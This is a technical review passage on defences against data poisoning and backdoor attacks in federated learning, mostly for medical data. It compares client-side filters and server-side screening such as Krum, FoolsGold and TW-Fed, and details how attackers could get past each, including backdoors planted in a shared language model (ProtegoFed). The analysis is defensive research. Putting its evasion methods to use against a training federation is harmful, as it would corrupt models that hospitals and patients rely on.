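Chen and colleagues also claim that the method adds no computational overhead to model training, although they acknowledge that the filtering takes extra time. They measured time per batch, which seems to leave out the clustering. The extra work is probably small for a hospital computer. With 6,000 images, 10 clusters and 1,000 features per image, one pass of k-means compares about 60 million pairs of numbers. A phone could do this too, but a sensor patch might not be able to.

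### Eight classes or fourteen

Chen and colleagues used eight clusters for the X-rays because, they write, ChestMNIST has eight classes. *MedMNIST v2* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2021), which they cite for the dataset, lists 14 labels. *MedMNIST Classification Decathlon* (2020), which describes the collection's first version, also lists 14 for ChestMNIST. Two other datasets in the collection have eight classes, but they show blood cells and kidney cells, so the labels "mass" and "nodule" would not fit them.

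The number may come from ChestX-ray8, an older collection. According to *DeepChest* (2025), its expanded version is ChestX-ray14, the source of the images in ChestMNIST. Chen and colleagues may have kept only eight of the labels, but they don't mention doing so.

The format of the labels is a bigger problem than their number. An X-ray in ChestMNIST can have several labels or none, but the filter assumes exactly one label per image. Chen and colleagues don't explain how they chose a single label for a patient with both a mass and a nodule, or how they calculated accuracy. Other researchers cannot reproduce the X-ray results without this information.

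The filter would also handle rare findings poorly if it used the full set of labels. *DeepChest* counts 227 hernias among the 112,120 images, or about 23 per client if they are spread evenly over ten clients. If each client had 14 clusters, the clusters would average 800 images, and hernia would be very unlikely to be the most common label in any of them. The filter would then probably delete every hernia image. Yang and colleagues note that software extracted the labels from text, so some were probably false before any attack.

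### Images instead of device signals

Chen and colleagues wrote about wristbands, smartphones and smart glasses but tested no signals from such devices. An ECG could be harder to filter than an image. MNIST digits are centred and similar in size, so the same pixel usually covers the same part of the digit. An ECG recording can start at any point in a heartbeat, so two normal recordings can have their peaks in different places. Because k-means compares features position by position, it might group recordings by starting point instead of diagnosis.

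If 90% of a client's recordings are normal and the clusters don't follow the diagnosis, "normal" would probably win every vote. The filter would then remove all the recordings of atrial fibrillation, with or without a poisoning attack. Clustering on the intervals between heartbeats might work better, because irregular intervals are typical of the condition. But that would be a different filter, and the results on digits and X-rays would be weak evidence of how well it works.

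### What the centroids reveal

A centroid is an average, so it usually hides individual patients. But the centroid of a cluster with one sample is that sample. A client has as many clusters as classes, so a hospital with only one case of a rare condition might send the server that patient's exact features. *On the privacy of federated Clustering* (2023) also warns that small or distinctive clusters could identify individuals.

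The same paper concludes that private data is very difficult to reconstruct from the centroids that clients reveal during federated k-means. *Breaking Privacy in Federated Clustering* (2025) contradicts this with an attack that exactly recovered private inputs in a substantial share of cases, in tests on synthetic, tabular and image data. The newer result is stronger evidence, because a successful attack disproves a general claim of safety. However, the attack compares centroids from successive rounds, and clients in Chen and colleagues' system send theirs only once.

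Medical devices keep producing data, so a working network would have to repeat the filtering. Suppose a cluster has 99 recordings with an average heart rate of 70.0, and after one new recording the average is 70.5. Anyone who knows both averages and the sizes of the cluster can calculate the new value:

$$100 \times 70.5 - 99 \times 70.0 = 120$$

The new patient's heart rate was 120. The same calculation works for every feature in the centroid, as long as the other samples stay in the same cluster.

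In Chen and colleagues' filter, clients also send their cluster assignments, which k-FED does not require. *Scalable and Sparsity-Aware Privacy-Preserving K-means Clustering with Application to Fraud Detection* (2022) notes that assignments show which samples are alike and that cluster sizes reveal the general distribution of the data. *Differentially Private Vertical Federated Clustering* (2022) studies a different setting, where each party has different information about the same people. It argues that both centroids and assignments need differential privacy, which adds random noise to hide individuals, and that assignments are much harder to protect.

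Chen and colleagues' paper does not make clear what the clients send, because it uses one symbol for both the cluster assignments and the groups of feature maps. If the clients sent the groups, the server would receive the features of every sample, which would defeat much of the purpose of federated learning. They seem more likely to send a list of cluster numbers, but a hospital would have to settle this before using the method.

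A dishonest server is another risk. *Dynamically Weighted Federated k-Means* (2023) notes that a server could send clients specially chosen centroids and learn about their data from the replies. Chen and colleagues do not protect the centroids or the assignments.

### False centroids and malicious clients

A malicious client can skip this filter, as it can any other, and still send normal-looking centroids unless the federation can prove that the filter ran.

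A malicious client could also damage the data of honest clients by sending false centroids. *Robust Federated Learning in a Heterogeneous Environment* (2019), which Chen and colleagues also cite, warns that an attacker can make the results of standard k-means arbitrarily bad by placing points far away.

In k-FED, the server begins with the centroids of one client. In Chen and colleagues' MNIST experiment, each client sends ten centroids and the server needs ten starting points, so one client could supply them all. If that client is malicious, it can send one plausible centroid and nine extremely distant ones. The server then assigns all the honest clients' centroids to the plausible one and reports that all their samples belong to one cluster. Each honest client therefore holds a single vote across all ten digits, keeps only its most common digit and deletes roughly nine-tenths of its images.

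This attack depends on how the server chooses its starting points, and Chen and colleagues describe that step too briefly to confirm that they follow k-FED. If each client sent fewer than ten centroids, the server would use the most distant centroids it could find as the remaining starting points, which would help the attacker further. The server could reject centroids with impossible values, but the attacker could then send false ones within the normal range.

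Clients could avoid the danger by ignoring the server's grouping and voting only on their own clusters. The filter would then gain nothing from the other clients except the shared network that computes the features.

### Follow-up since 2022

Chen and colleagues posted their preprint on November 3, 2022. They thank anonymous reviewers, which suggests they had submitted it for publication, but the preprint's record lists no journal or conference version. No one appears to have independently replicated the work or compared it directly with later client-side filters.

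In March 2023, the same group released *Multi-metrics adaptively identifies backdoors in Federated learning*. This defence screens updates at the server using several measures at once and adjusts the weight of each, so it also applies to malicious clients.

*One-Shot Federated Clustering of Non-Independent Completely Distributed Data* (2026) cites several federated clustering methods that are newer than k-FED and also need only one round of communication. They include one for data with many features and a secure form of k-means. Replacing k-FED in the filter with either of these might produce better clusters or leak less information about patients. The client would still need a different voting rule for clusters in which most of the labels are false.

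## Newer filters that run on the client before training

Chen and colleagues' clustering filter takes a majority vote within each cluster. When most of the labels in a cluster are false, the vote picks the wrong label, and the server can do little to correct it. Later filters use other tests to separate bad samples from good ones. Some also give badly poisoned clients information about clean data elsewhere in the federation.

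### Deleting some images and blurring others

Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues (2026), in *FL-PBM*, describe a filter against backdoors that works through a client's images one label at a time. For each label, the client takes six steps:

1. It adds a harmless pattern to every image as a common reference.
2. It reduces each image to a few numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the images differ most.
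3. It fits a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the images as two overlapping bell-shaped groups, and assigns each image to the likelier group.
4. It treats the larger group as clean and the smaller one as suspicious, provided that the two are far enough apart.
5. It takes the harmless pattern out again and deletes the suspicious images.
6. It blurs parts of the remaining images that lie closest to the suspicious group.

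The fourth step measures separation with the silhouette score. For image $i$, this is

$$\psi_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)}$$

where $a_i$ is its average distance to the other images in its own group and $b_i$ its average distance to the images in the other group. The filter accepts the split only if the average score exceeds 0.9. An image with that score lies ten times as far from the other group as from its own. This strict limit should protect clients with clean data, because ordinary variation rarely splits a class so sharply.

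The blurring is meant to weaken triggers in poisoned images that escaped deletion. The client finds the pixels that vary together among the suspicious images, since those pixels probably contain the trigger, and blurs only that region. It applies a stronger blur to images that are closer to the suspicious group.

Two parts of the design are hard to explain. Wehbi and colleagues say that the harmless pattern makes the groups easier to separate, but they don't test the filter without it. If the client simply adds the same pattern to every image, all the images shift by the same amount, which doesn't affect PCA because it depends only on differences between images. A small trigger can also produce a score above 0.9, which is surprising because photographs of traffic signs vary widely in lighting, and that should affect PCA more than a few altered pixels in a corner. Wehbi and colleagues don't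 report how often the split passed the test.

### Results on traffic signs

Wehbi and colleagues used the ten most common classes from a German and a Belgian collection of traffic-sign photographs. In each round, 30% of the participating clients were malicious and added a half-transparent triangle with 5-pixel sides to between 30% and 70% of the images in a source class. Wehbi and colleagues assume that the filter runs in a trusted execution environment, so the malicious clients could not switch it off and in practice behaved like honest clients with poisoned data.

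The table gives the filter's results after 200 rounds, except that the 97% figure for clean accuracy comes from round 100.

| Signs | Client data | Triggers | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | IID | One | Above 93% | About 5% |
| German | IID | Several | Above 93% | Below 5% |
| German | Non-IID | One | About 90% | About 0% |
| German | Non-IID | Several | Above 86% | Near 0% |
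| Belgian | IID | One | Above 97% | About 0% |
| Belgian | IID | Several | Above 96% | Near 0% |
| Belgian | Non-IID | One | 89% | 0% |
| Belgian | Non-IID | Several | About 86% | Near 0% |

The abstract claims that the filter reduced attack success by up to 95% compared with FedAvg. This fits these figures, because attacks on plain FedAvg often succeeded more than 90% of the time. The abstract also claims clean accuracy of over 90% in most experiments, but that clearly holds only for the four IID settings.

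The two other defences tested were LPSF, which prunes weak connections in the network, and RDFL, which compares the clients' models and removes outliers. On the German signs with IID data and one trigger, the attack success rate after 100 rounds was about 60% with LPSF, 20% with RDFL and under 10% with FL-PBM. RDFL had slightly higher clean accuracy in that test, at about 94%. With non-IID data its accuracy fell to about 32%, probably because honest clients' models then differ so much that RDFL mistakes them for outliers.

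Wehbi and colleagues don't report how many clean images the filter deleted or blurred, or how it performed without an attack. The filter may have slowed learning in one test, on the German signs with non-IID data and one trigger. By round 100, FedAvg had reached a clean accuracy of about 90%, while FL-PBM had only passed 85%, though it caught up by round 200.

The filter also requires poisoned images to be a minority within each label. In the German IID tests, each client had 150 images per class. If an attacker relabelled 70% of one class as another, the second class would contain 105 poisoned images and 150 genuine ones, making it 41% poisoned. If poisoned images were the majority, the filter would delete the genuine images and keep the poisoned ones. The client could not detect this mistake because it learns nothing about other clients' data.

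### Correcting a client with a global centroid

*ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter that can correct an honest client whose data is poisoned. The clients are several organisations that train a shared language model on questions and answers collected from users, some of whom plant backdoors.

The filter examines each sample's gradient, which is the change that sample alone would cause in the model's parameters. Zhao and colleagues argue that the model learns a trigger faster than it learns clean questions, because the trigger always leads to the same output while clean questions have many different answers, and that poisoned samples therefore have recognisably different gradients.

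Before training starts, each client computes the gradient of every sample for a small part of the model (16,384 parameters). It applies a discrete cosine transform to each gradient, rewriting it as a mixture of slow and fast waves. The client then compresses each result to two numbers and clusters the samples. It sends the server the centroid of its largest cluster, computed from the uncompressed values because each client compresses its data differently.

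The server clusters these centroids and averages those in the largest cluster to get a global centroid. Each client adds the global centroid to its data as one more sample, clusters the data again, and keeps only the samples in the same cluster as the global centroid. A client whose largest cluster is poisoned can therefore identify its smaller cluster as the clean one.

To limit false removals, each client runs two clustering algorithms and uses the result with the higher silhouette score. If one score is below 0.2 and the other below 0.4, the client treats all its data as clean. In one set of tests with uneven poisoning, removing this rule lowered the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 84.4 to 69.6 out of 100.

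The wave transform may contribute less than the gradients. It turns a list of two numbers into their sum and difference, each divided by $\sqrt{2}$, so (5, 3) becomes about (5.66, 1.41) and (1, 3) becomes about (2.83, −1.41). The two points are 4 apart before and after the transform. It preserves all distances in this way, and Zhao and colleagues' formulas keep all of its output, so clustering the untransformed gradients should give essentially the same groups. Zhao and colleagues do not report this comparison.

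### How much poison it found

In the main experiments, Zhao and colleagues used four question-and-answer datasets, four kinds of trigger and 25 clients, each with 10% poisoned data. The filter's recall was 100% in 14 of the 16 combinations of dataset and trigger, and 99.4% and 92.0% in the other two. The attack success rate fell to zero in all 16.

The filter also removed clean samples. The combination with 92.0% recall had an F1 score of 82.71, which implies a precision of about 75%. For every 1,000 samples, the filter would remove 92 of the 100 poisoned ones and about 30 clean ones. (The running text reports 99.08% recall and an F1 score of 79.12 for what appears to be the same test.) On the smallest model, which has about a billion parameters, precision was only about 53%, so nearly half of the removed samples were clean. But when no data was poisoned, the filter lowered accuracy by less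 than one percentage point on each collection.

Zhao and colleagues also measured how much poisoned data it takes to backdoor an unprotected model. When all clients had the same share of poisoned data, the backdoor began to appear at about 2% and became pronounced at around 10%. Three of their datasets have 5,000 training samples each, so 2% would be 100 samples, or four at each of 25 clients. Update screening would struggle here because no client would send a clean update to compare the others against. In another test, only some clients had poisoned data, and it made up 10% of the data at each of them. The attack success rate rose quickly as the number of affected clients increased.

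### When local filtering fails

Zhao and colleagues also tested GraCeFul, an earlier gradient filter for data held in one place. Ten clients each ran it on their own data, with 10% of the samples poisoned. In one test it found only 48.82% of the poisoned samples, and the attack still succeeded 86.27% of the time. Its F1 score of 21.25 implies a precision of about 14%, compared with 10% for removing samples at random.

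Zhao and colleagues blame the small number of samples at each client, but that cannot be the whole explanation. On another collection, FreebaseQA, each client had only 200 samples, yet GraCeFul found every poisoned sample with all four kinds of trigger and reduced the attack success rate to zero. With a different language model, its recall on the first collection also rose to between 66% and 79%. Local filtering can therefore work, but not reliably.

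Tests of ProtegoFed with and without its global centroid provide better evidence that sharing information helps, because the rest of the filter stayed the same. When some clients had mostly poisoned data, recall was about 50% without the global centroid and close to 100% with it. In a more extreme test, 40% of the clients had 10% poisoned data and the other 60% had 70%. Recall was 11.09% without the global centroid and 98.76% with it.

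That last result depended on having two attackers. Each controlled the data of 30% of the clients and used a different trigger, so the 40% of clients with mostly clean data formed the largest group of centroids. If one attacker had poisoned all the affected clients with the same trigger, their centroids would probably have formed the largest group, and the server would then have instructed clean clients to keep the wrong samples. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the filter fails when poisoned data dominates at every client.

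The filter also does not stop malicious clients from training on poisoned data. When 40% of the clients sent false centroids and skipped the filter, honest clients still found 99.49% of their own poisoned samples. But the attack succeeded 40.29% of the time until Zhao and colleagues added a defence that screens updates.

### A shared filter for mislabelled data

For accidental label errors, Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *FedDiv*, developed a filter that relies on training loss, which tends to be higher for samples with false labels. Each client fits a mixture of two bell curves to its losses, one for correct labels and one for false ones. For a sample with loss $\ell$, the probability that its label is correct is

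$$P(\text{correct} \mid \ell) = \frac{\pi_1 N(\ell; \mu_1, \sigma_1)}{\pi_1 N(\ell; \mu_1, \sigma_1) + \pi_2 N(\ell; \mu_2, \sigma_2)}$$

$N$ is the height of a bell curve with average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the shares of correct and false labels. Suppose 80% of the labels are correct, and their losses average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Losses for the false labels average 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.8. A sample with a loss of 0.5 then has a 97% chance of being correctly labelled, while a sample with a loss of 1.0 has about a 1% chance.

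A client working alone may misjudge its data. The method always fits two curves, so a client with no false labels may still flag some correct ones. In FedDiv, each client sends the server the average, variance and share of each of its two curves, six numbers in total. The server averages these numbers across clients, giving more weight to clients with more data, and returns a global filter. For clients absent from the current round, it uses their latest numbers.

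Unlike ProtegoFed, which filters once, FedDiv filters in every round. If more than 10% of a client's labels look false, the client discards those labels but keeps the samples. It gives a sample a new label if the shared model is at least 75% confident in its prediction. It then trains only on samples for which the shared model and the client's own model agree. A client with fewer suspect labels trains on all its data unchanged. A hospital with 22,400 recordings could therefore train on more than 2,000 labels that its own filter flagged as false.

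Li and colleagues first tested random label errors on CIFAR-10. In the hardest IID setting, each client had an 80% chance of having false labels, and affected clients had at least half their labels replaced at random. FedDiv reached 91.44% accuracy, compared with 72.00% for FedAvg and 90.59% for FedCorr, the next-best method. On Clothing1M, a collection of clothing photographs with real labelling errors, the gain over FedAvg was much smaller, with FedDiv reaching 72.96% and FedAvg 70.49%.

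In non-IID tests, the global filter gave higher accuracy than separate local filters. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 85.31% with the global filter and 81.34% with local ones, though results varied by several points between runs. On CIFAR-100, which has more classes, the figures were 74.47% and 71.37%, with less variation.

Other federated methods share different information. In *Robust Federated Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020), clients and the server exchange the average features of each class. In *Learning Locally, Revising Globally* (2024), the server fits the mixture itself, using information such as each sample's loss. A hospital with 22,400 recordings would send 22,400 numbers instead of six, and unusually high losses could reveal to the server which patients are atypical.

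### Medical images with disputed labels

*FedGSCA* (Ye, Huangfu and colleagues, 2025) adapted this approach to medical images. Its clients also send six numbers describing two bell curves, but the probability a sample needs to count as correctly labelled varies between 0.5 and 0.8, and is higher when a client's losses vary widely. For doubtful samples, the training also allows several plausible labels instead of only one.

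The experiments used images from swallowed camera capsules, retinal photographs, and microscope slides of the colon. On the capsule images, with half of all labels wrong at random, the method had an F1 score of 77.39, compared with 56.81 for FedAvg. Another noise filter, FedFixer, scored 77.12, so most of the gain over FedAvg did not depend on this design.

The colon slides are a more realistic test because the errors in their labels are real. Three pathologists disagreed on about 40% of the training slides, and Ye and colleagues picked one pathologist's opinion at random for each. The method reached an F1 score of 76.92, the highest of the methods compared, but replacing its shared filter with local ones lowered the score by only 0.60 points. The results on these slides and on Clothing1M suggest that noise filters help less with real errors than with random ones.

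To avoid losing rare conditions, Ye and colleagues also lowered the confidence required for the shared model to relabel a sample as a rare class. Their formula may lower it too far, because it depends on how often the model predicts a class as well as how confident it is. Suppose the model is equally confident about two classes but predicts one for 80% of samples and the other for 2%. The required confidence is 0.8 for the common class and 0.02 for the rare one. With ten classes, the top prediction always has a probability of at least 0.1, so a threshold of 0.02 would never prevent a wrong relabelling.

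### Whether noise filters catch deliberate poison

None of these noise filters was tested against an attacker, but one experiment resembles label flipping. Ye and colleagues changed 20% of the labels on the capsule pictures, giving all the mislabelled pictures in a class the same wrong label. Their method scored 86.16, compared with 74.35 for FedAvg. A noise filter may therefore catch flipped labels if most samples of the affected class are still labelled correctly. If false labels outnumbered correct ones, the correctly labelled samples would have the higher losses, and the filter would discard them instead.

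Backdoors are harder to filter out. Zhao and colleagues argue that models learn triggers faster than ordinary data. If so, poisoned samples will soon have low losses and look correctly labelled. *FedRG* (2026) points out that models eventually memorise accidental label errors too, which hides them from a loss filter in the same way. FedDiv is especially exposed to backdoors because it trains for a while before it starts filtering, so the model has time to learn a trigger.

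The 10% rule in FedDiv and FedGSCA can also let an attacker's data into training. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, a backdoor began to work at about 2% poison. A hospital whose only false labels were those 2% would fall below the 10% limit and train on all its data, even if the filter had flagged every poisoned sample. The rule suits scattered mistakes, which do little harm at that level, but not deliberate poisoning.

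### From images and text to device signals

None of these experiments used heart signals, glucose readings or motion data from wearables. The closest is in *Labeling Chaos to Learning Harmony* (2022), which tests a federated method for handling label errors on SpeechCommands, a set of short recordings of spoken words. Speech, like an ECG, is a signal measured over time. Across five datasets, including SpeechCommands and the medical image set PathMNIST, the method improved recognition by an average of 22% when 60% of the labels were wrong. This is encouraging for mislabelled signals, but it doesn't show that the method would find a trigger in an ECG.

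FL-PBM's blurring could distort the height and width of an ECG's sharp peaks, which help doctors make a diagnosis, whereas a slightly blurred traffic sign is still recognisable. The filter also looks for the trigger at the same position in every image, so it could miss a spike that an attacker places at a different point in each recording. Even a trigger tied to the heartbeat would change position between recordings, because they can start anywhere in a beat.

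ProtegoFed might have trouble with any model that chooses from a short list of diagnoses. It works on text partly because clean answers vary while the attacker's output is always the same. In an ECG classifier, thousands of clean recordings also share one output, "normal". Their gradients could form the largest cluster at every hospital. The global centroid would then represent normal recordings instead of clean ones, and each hospital would keep the normal recordings and delete the arrhythmias. Clustering each diagnosis separately might avoid this, but a hospital may have too few cases of a rare diagnosis to cluster.

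FedDiv needs only a loss for each sample, so it would be the easiest to apply to device signals. However, a model that predicts glucose will probably make its largest errors when a patient's level falls suddenly, so a loss filter could remove these important, genuine readings as faulty.

### What clients share

A client running FL-PBM sends only its model update, so the filter adds no privacy risk but gets no help from other clients. The six numbers shared in FedDiv and FedGSCA reveal roughly how many of a hospital's labels look false, which it may not want others to know, but very little about any patient. ProtegoFed's centroid contains 16,384 numbers. Zhao and colleagues chose to send this average because attackers can reconstruct individual samples from their gradients. An average over hundreds of samples should be much safer, although they offer no formal guarantee.

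| Filter | Signal used | Information shared | Data tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FL-PBM, by Wehbi and colleagues | Groups of images within each label | Model update only | Traffic signs | Attack success rate of about 5% or less after 200 rounds |
| ProtegoFed, by Zhao and colleagues | Gradient of each sample | One centroid per client, sent once | Questions and answers | Recall of 92% to 100% and no successful attacks in the main tests |
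| FedDiv, by Li and colleagues | Training loss | Six numbers per client in each round | Photographs of objects and clothing | Accuracy of 72.96% with real label errors, against 70.49% for FedAvg |
| FedGSCA, by Ye and colleagues | Training loss | Six numbers per client in each round | Capsule, retina and colon images | F1 score of 77.39 with half the capsule labels wrong, against 56.81 for FedAvg |

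## Screening model updates when a client cannot be trusted

A malicious client can skip its data filter. It can also leave its records unchanged and alter the update after training, which researchers call model poisoning. A data filter cannot detect this, so the server has to screen the updates it receives.

The server has no correct update to use as a reference, so it can only compare the clients' updates with one another. Most screening methods therefore assume that most clients are honest and that honest updates resemble one another. The second assumption is weak for hospitals, whose patients, devices and coding habits differ.

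### Krum

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced in 2017, picks the single update that lies closest to its neighbours. With $n$ clients, of which the server expects at most $f$ to be attackers, client $i$ gets the score

$$s_i = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert u_i - u_j \rVert^2$$

Here $u_i$ is client $i$'s update and $N_i$ is the set of the $n - f - 2$ updates nearest to it. The server applies the update with the lowest score and ignores the others.

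If five clients each send one number and the server is configured for one attacker, Krum uses $5 - 1 - 2 = 2$ neighbours for each client.

| Update | Two nearest updates | Squared distances | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.1 and 0.9 | 0.01 + 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 1.1 | 1.0 and 0.9 | 0.01 + 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 and 1.1 | 0.01 + 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1.3 | 1.1 and 1.0 | 0.04 + 0.09 | 0.13 |
| −3.0 | 0.9 and 1.0 | 15.21 + 16.00 | 31.21 |

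Krum selects 1.0. The four honest clients average 1.075, but including the attacker's update lowers the plain mean to 0.26, which would have cancelled about three-quarters of the honest clients' progress.

Krum's guarantee for $n$ clients and $f$ attackers requires $n > 2f + 2$, so it needs at least five clients to withstand one attacker. The four hospitals in the FedCVD benchmark would be too few. The limit exists because attackers can send identical updates. If two of five clients send −3.0 and the server sets $f$ to 2, Krum scores each client by its distance to only one neighbour. The two attackers are at a distance of zero from each other, so Krum selects −3.0. The server also has to choose $f$ in advance, but Mármol Campos, González-Vidal and colleagues (2025) point out in *FLAegis* that the number of attackers is hard to know in practice.

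Even when it works, Krum keeps only one update per round. Multi-Krum discards fewer by averaging several low-scoring updates. Both can miss a small backdoor because they measure distance across all parameters. If two honest updates differ by 0.01 in each of 100,000 parameters, their squared distance is 10. A backdoor that changes 50 parameters by 0.2 each adds only about 2 to that distance.

### Trimmed mean and median

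Trimmed mean and median treat each parameter separately. Trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. In the example with five updates, dropping one value at each end leaves 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, which average 1.0. The median is the middle value, which is also 1.0.

The trimmed mean withstands as many attackers as the number of values it drops from each end. *A robust and verifiable federated learning framework for preventing data poisonous threats* (Alruwaili and Moulahi, 2026) gives twice that number, which is too high because attackers can all push in the same direction. If two of five clients sent −3.0 and the others sent 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, dropping one value from each end would leave one false value, and the result would be about −0.37. The median withstands attackers as long as they make up less than half of the clients.

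Median and trimmed-mean aggregation can both stop a model from learning about rare conditions. Suppose only one of ten hospitals treats patients with a certain arrhythmia. For a parameter that helps to recognise it, that hospital sends an update of 1 and the others send values close to 0. An equally weighted average moves the parameter by about 0.1, while the median and trimmed mean leave it almost unchanged. A single hospital planting a backdoor would produce the same pattern, so neither rule can block the backdoor without also blocking the rare diagnosis.

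Attackers can also keep their updates within the range of honest ones. Mármol Campos and colleagues tested an attack called "Little Is Enough", in which malicious clients average their own updates and shift each parameter by a small multiple of its standard deviation. A larger shift can go unnoticed when the honest hospitals' updates vary more.

### AUROR and FoolsGold

AUROR looks for parameters on which the clients' values split into two clearly separate groups. The server excludes any client that is repeatedly in the smaller group and averages the rest. In the five-number example, it would exclude −3.0 and return 1.075, the average of the four honest clients' values. AUROR needs an honest majority, since otherwise the smaller group is the honest one. Even with an honest majority, it can exclude honest clients whose data differ from the rest. If three hospitals treat adults and two treat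 children, whose hearts beat faster, the updates may split into those two groups. In the tests by Chen and colleagues described earlier, AUROR let through more attacks than Krum or FoolsGold.

FoolsGold makes the opposite assumption about honest clients. It expects their updates to differ because their data differs, while attackers who want the same false answer send similar updates. The server adds up each client's updates over past rounds and compares every pair by cosine similarity:

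$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for updates that point in the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. A client that closely resembles another gets a weight near zero. Suppose two honest clients send (1, 0) and (0, 1), and three attackers each send (−1, −1). The attackers have a similarity of 1 with one another, so their weights fall to near zero. The honest clients have a similarity of 0 with each other and keep their weights, even though they are in the minority.

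FoolsGold has no fixed limit on the number of attackers, but it is likely to miss one who acts alone. This is a serious weakness for a hospital federation, where an intruder may well control only one site. FoolsGold could also give less weight to two honest hospitals with similar patients and the same equipment, because their updates resemble each other.

### FedSecure-Chain and its blockchain log

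In Alruwaili and Moulahi's system, FedSecure-Chain, the server first looks for suspicious updates, either by comparing each one with the average update or by building a graph of which updates resemble one another. It then combines the remaining updates with a robust rule such as Krum or the median and records the round on a blockchain, a shared log that no single party can rewrite.

The experiment used breast cancer data, with 30 measurements of cell samples from each of 569 tumours. Ten simulated clients held about 40 training records each, 397 in total. The test set had 86 records, so each misclassified patient lowers accuracy by more than a percentage point. Without an attack, accuracy was 94.2%.

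| Attack | Accuracy without defence | Attack success rate without defence | Accuracy with defence | Attack success rate with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | 82% | 48% | 92.8% | 12.0% |
| Model poisoning | 75% | 65% | 91.3% | 18.2% |
| Backdoor | 84% | 42% | 93.1% | 15.4% |

These figures may not all be measurements. Alruwaili and Moulahi write that they "adopt expected detection scores" and that the attack success rates without a defence "were adjusted to scientifically realistic values". A reader cannot tell how far the experiments support the table.

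The detection scores are also hard to reconcile with the detection rule. The server flags a client if its similarity to the average update is more than two standard deviations below the mean similarity. In any set of numbers, fewer than a fifth can lie that far below the mean, so with ten clients the rule can flag at most one per round. The undefended results come from runs in which two of the ten clients (20%) were malicious. If the defended runs also had two, the rule would miss at least half of the attackers in each round, yet the reported recall for label flipping is 90%.

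To log the updates, the server computes a hash of each one, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the update. It combines the hashes into one and writes the result to Ethereum, a public blockchain. A private ledger holds a trust score for each client. An auditor can later check whether anyone, including the people who run the server, changed or deleted an update. That would help in tracing an attack, but it doesn't detect poisoning, because a poisoned update also gets a valid hash.

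A client's trust score falls by 0.1 when the server flags it and rises by 0.05 when it does not. A client flagged in one round out of three therefore has no net loss of trust, which would help an attacker who poisons only occasionally.

Alruwaili and Moulahi put the cost of the public log at $0.05 per round in one place and $1.51 in another. The higher figure is the total cost of four transactions, $15.11, divided by ten rounds. Writing to the log every round, as the design requires, would cost about $3.78 per round at the same prices. A hospital could easily afford any of these.

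### FedMamba-IoMT

Two systems from August 2026 train intrusion detectors for medical networks, so their results concern network traffic, not patient data. Al-Sharo and colleagues built FedMamba-IoMT around a compact model with about 135,000 parameters. In their simulations, six of ten clients trained in each round. The server calculated the median of the updates for each parameter and accepted only updates whose cosine similarity to the resulting median update was at least 0.8.

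Each accepted client's weight depends partly on how much data it has and partly on the error it reports for its own model. Only the client can check that error, so a malicious client can send random parameters and claim a very low one. When 20% of clients did this without the filter in place, accuracy fell to 92.15%, compared with 94.85% for plain FedAvg, so relying on the reported error made the system easier to attack. The filter raised accuracy to 97.51%.

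Al-Sharo and colleagues claim in their abstract over 95% accuracy with 30% malicious clients under all three attacks tested, but they report 93.75% under model poisoning, compared with 78.62% for FedAvg. For what appears to be the same label-flipping test, they give 95.18% in the text and 98.72% in a table. All these figures come from a dataset of industrial and general-purpose sensors, including soil moisture and water level sensors. The team also tested the detector on medical device traffic, but the detailed results against malicious clients are for the industrial data.

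An update that just passes at a cosine similarity of 0.8 can have 60% of its length in a direction of the attacker's choice, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Cosine similarity also ignores the length of an update, so the attacker can multiply the whole update by ten without changing its similarity. A limit on the length of updates, known as norm clipping, would prevent this scaling, but the published procedure does not include one.

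Random client selection can also leave a round without an honest majority. If three of ten clients are malicious and the server picks six at random, it picks all three in one round out of six on average. Half of the updates in that round are malicious, and the median no longer reliably reflects the honest ones.

### TW-Fed

AL-Mashakbah, Alqammaz and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Defense in the Medical Edge*, describe TW-Fed, which tries to screen updates that the server cannot read. Each client hides its update of 119,812 numbers under a random mask and openly sends a summary of 1,024 numbers. The server compares each summary with the median summary and adjusts the client's trust score:

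$$\tau_{\text{new}} = 0.9\,\tau_{\text{old}} + 0.1\,q$$

The value $q$ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when the summary is closer to the median. In the next round, the client multiplies its update by its trust score and its number of records before masking it. The masks cancel when the server adds the updates.

AL-Mashakbah and colleagues simulated 20 gateways, 16 of which trained in each of 100 rounds. Malicious clients labelled all attack traffic as harmless. Each cell gives accuracy, then macro-F1, which weights all four types of traffic equally.

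| Share of malicious clients | FedAvg | Krum | TW-Fed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.18% / 90.62% | 96.11% / 94.58% | 98.12% / 97.01% |
| 30% | 82.14% / 74.96% | 92.07% / 88.54% | 97.06% / 95.88% |
| 50% | 61.80% / 50.20% | 86.02% / 80.95% | 93.41% / 90.27% |

Harmless traffic makes up 80% of the test data, so a detector that never raised an alarm would be 80% accurate. FedAvg's accuracy of 82.14% is only slightly higher, so macro-F1 is the better measure. The comparison with 50% malicious clients is unfair to Krum, which was set to expect four attackers when there were eight. With 30% malicious clients, a backdoor succeeded 91.5% of the time under FedAvg, 21.3% under Krum and 6.8% under TW-Fed.

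These are the developers' own results, with one number per setting and no measure of variation. They appeared in the *International Journal of Advanced Computer Science and Applications*, which is not a leading venue for security research, and no one else seems to have replicated them.

The larger problem is that TW-Fed relies on each client to reduce its own influence. A malicious client with a trust score of 0.1 can multiply its update by 1 instead, and the mask hides this from the server. It can also send the summary of an honest update with a masked, poisoned one. AL-Mashakbah and colleagues acknowledge that the server cannot verify the weighting. In their experiments, attackers poisoned their own data but apparently followed the rest of the protocol, so the good results may not hold against clients that break it.

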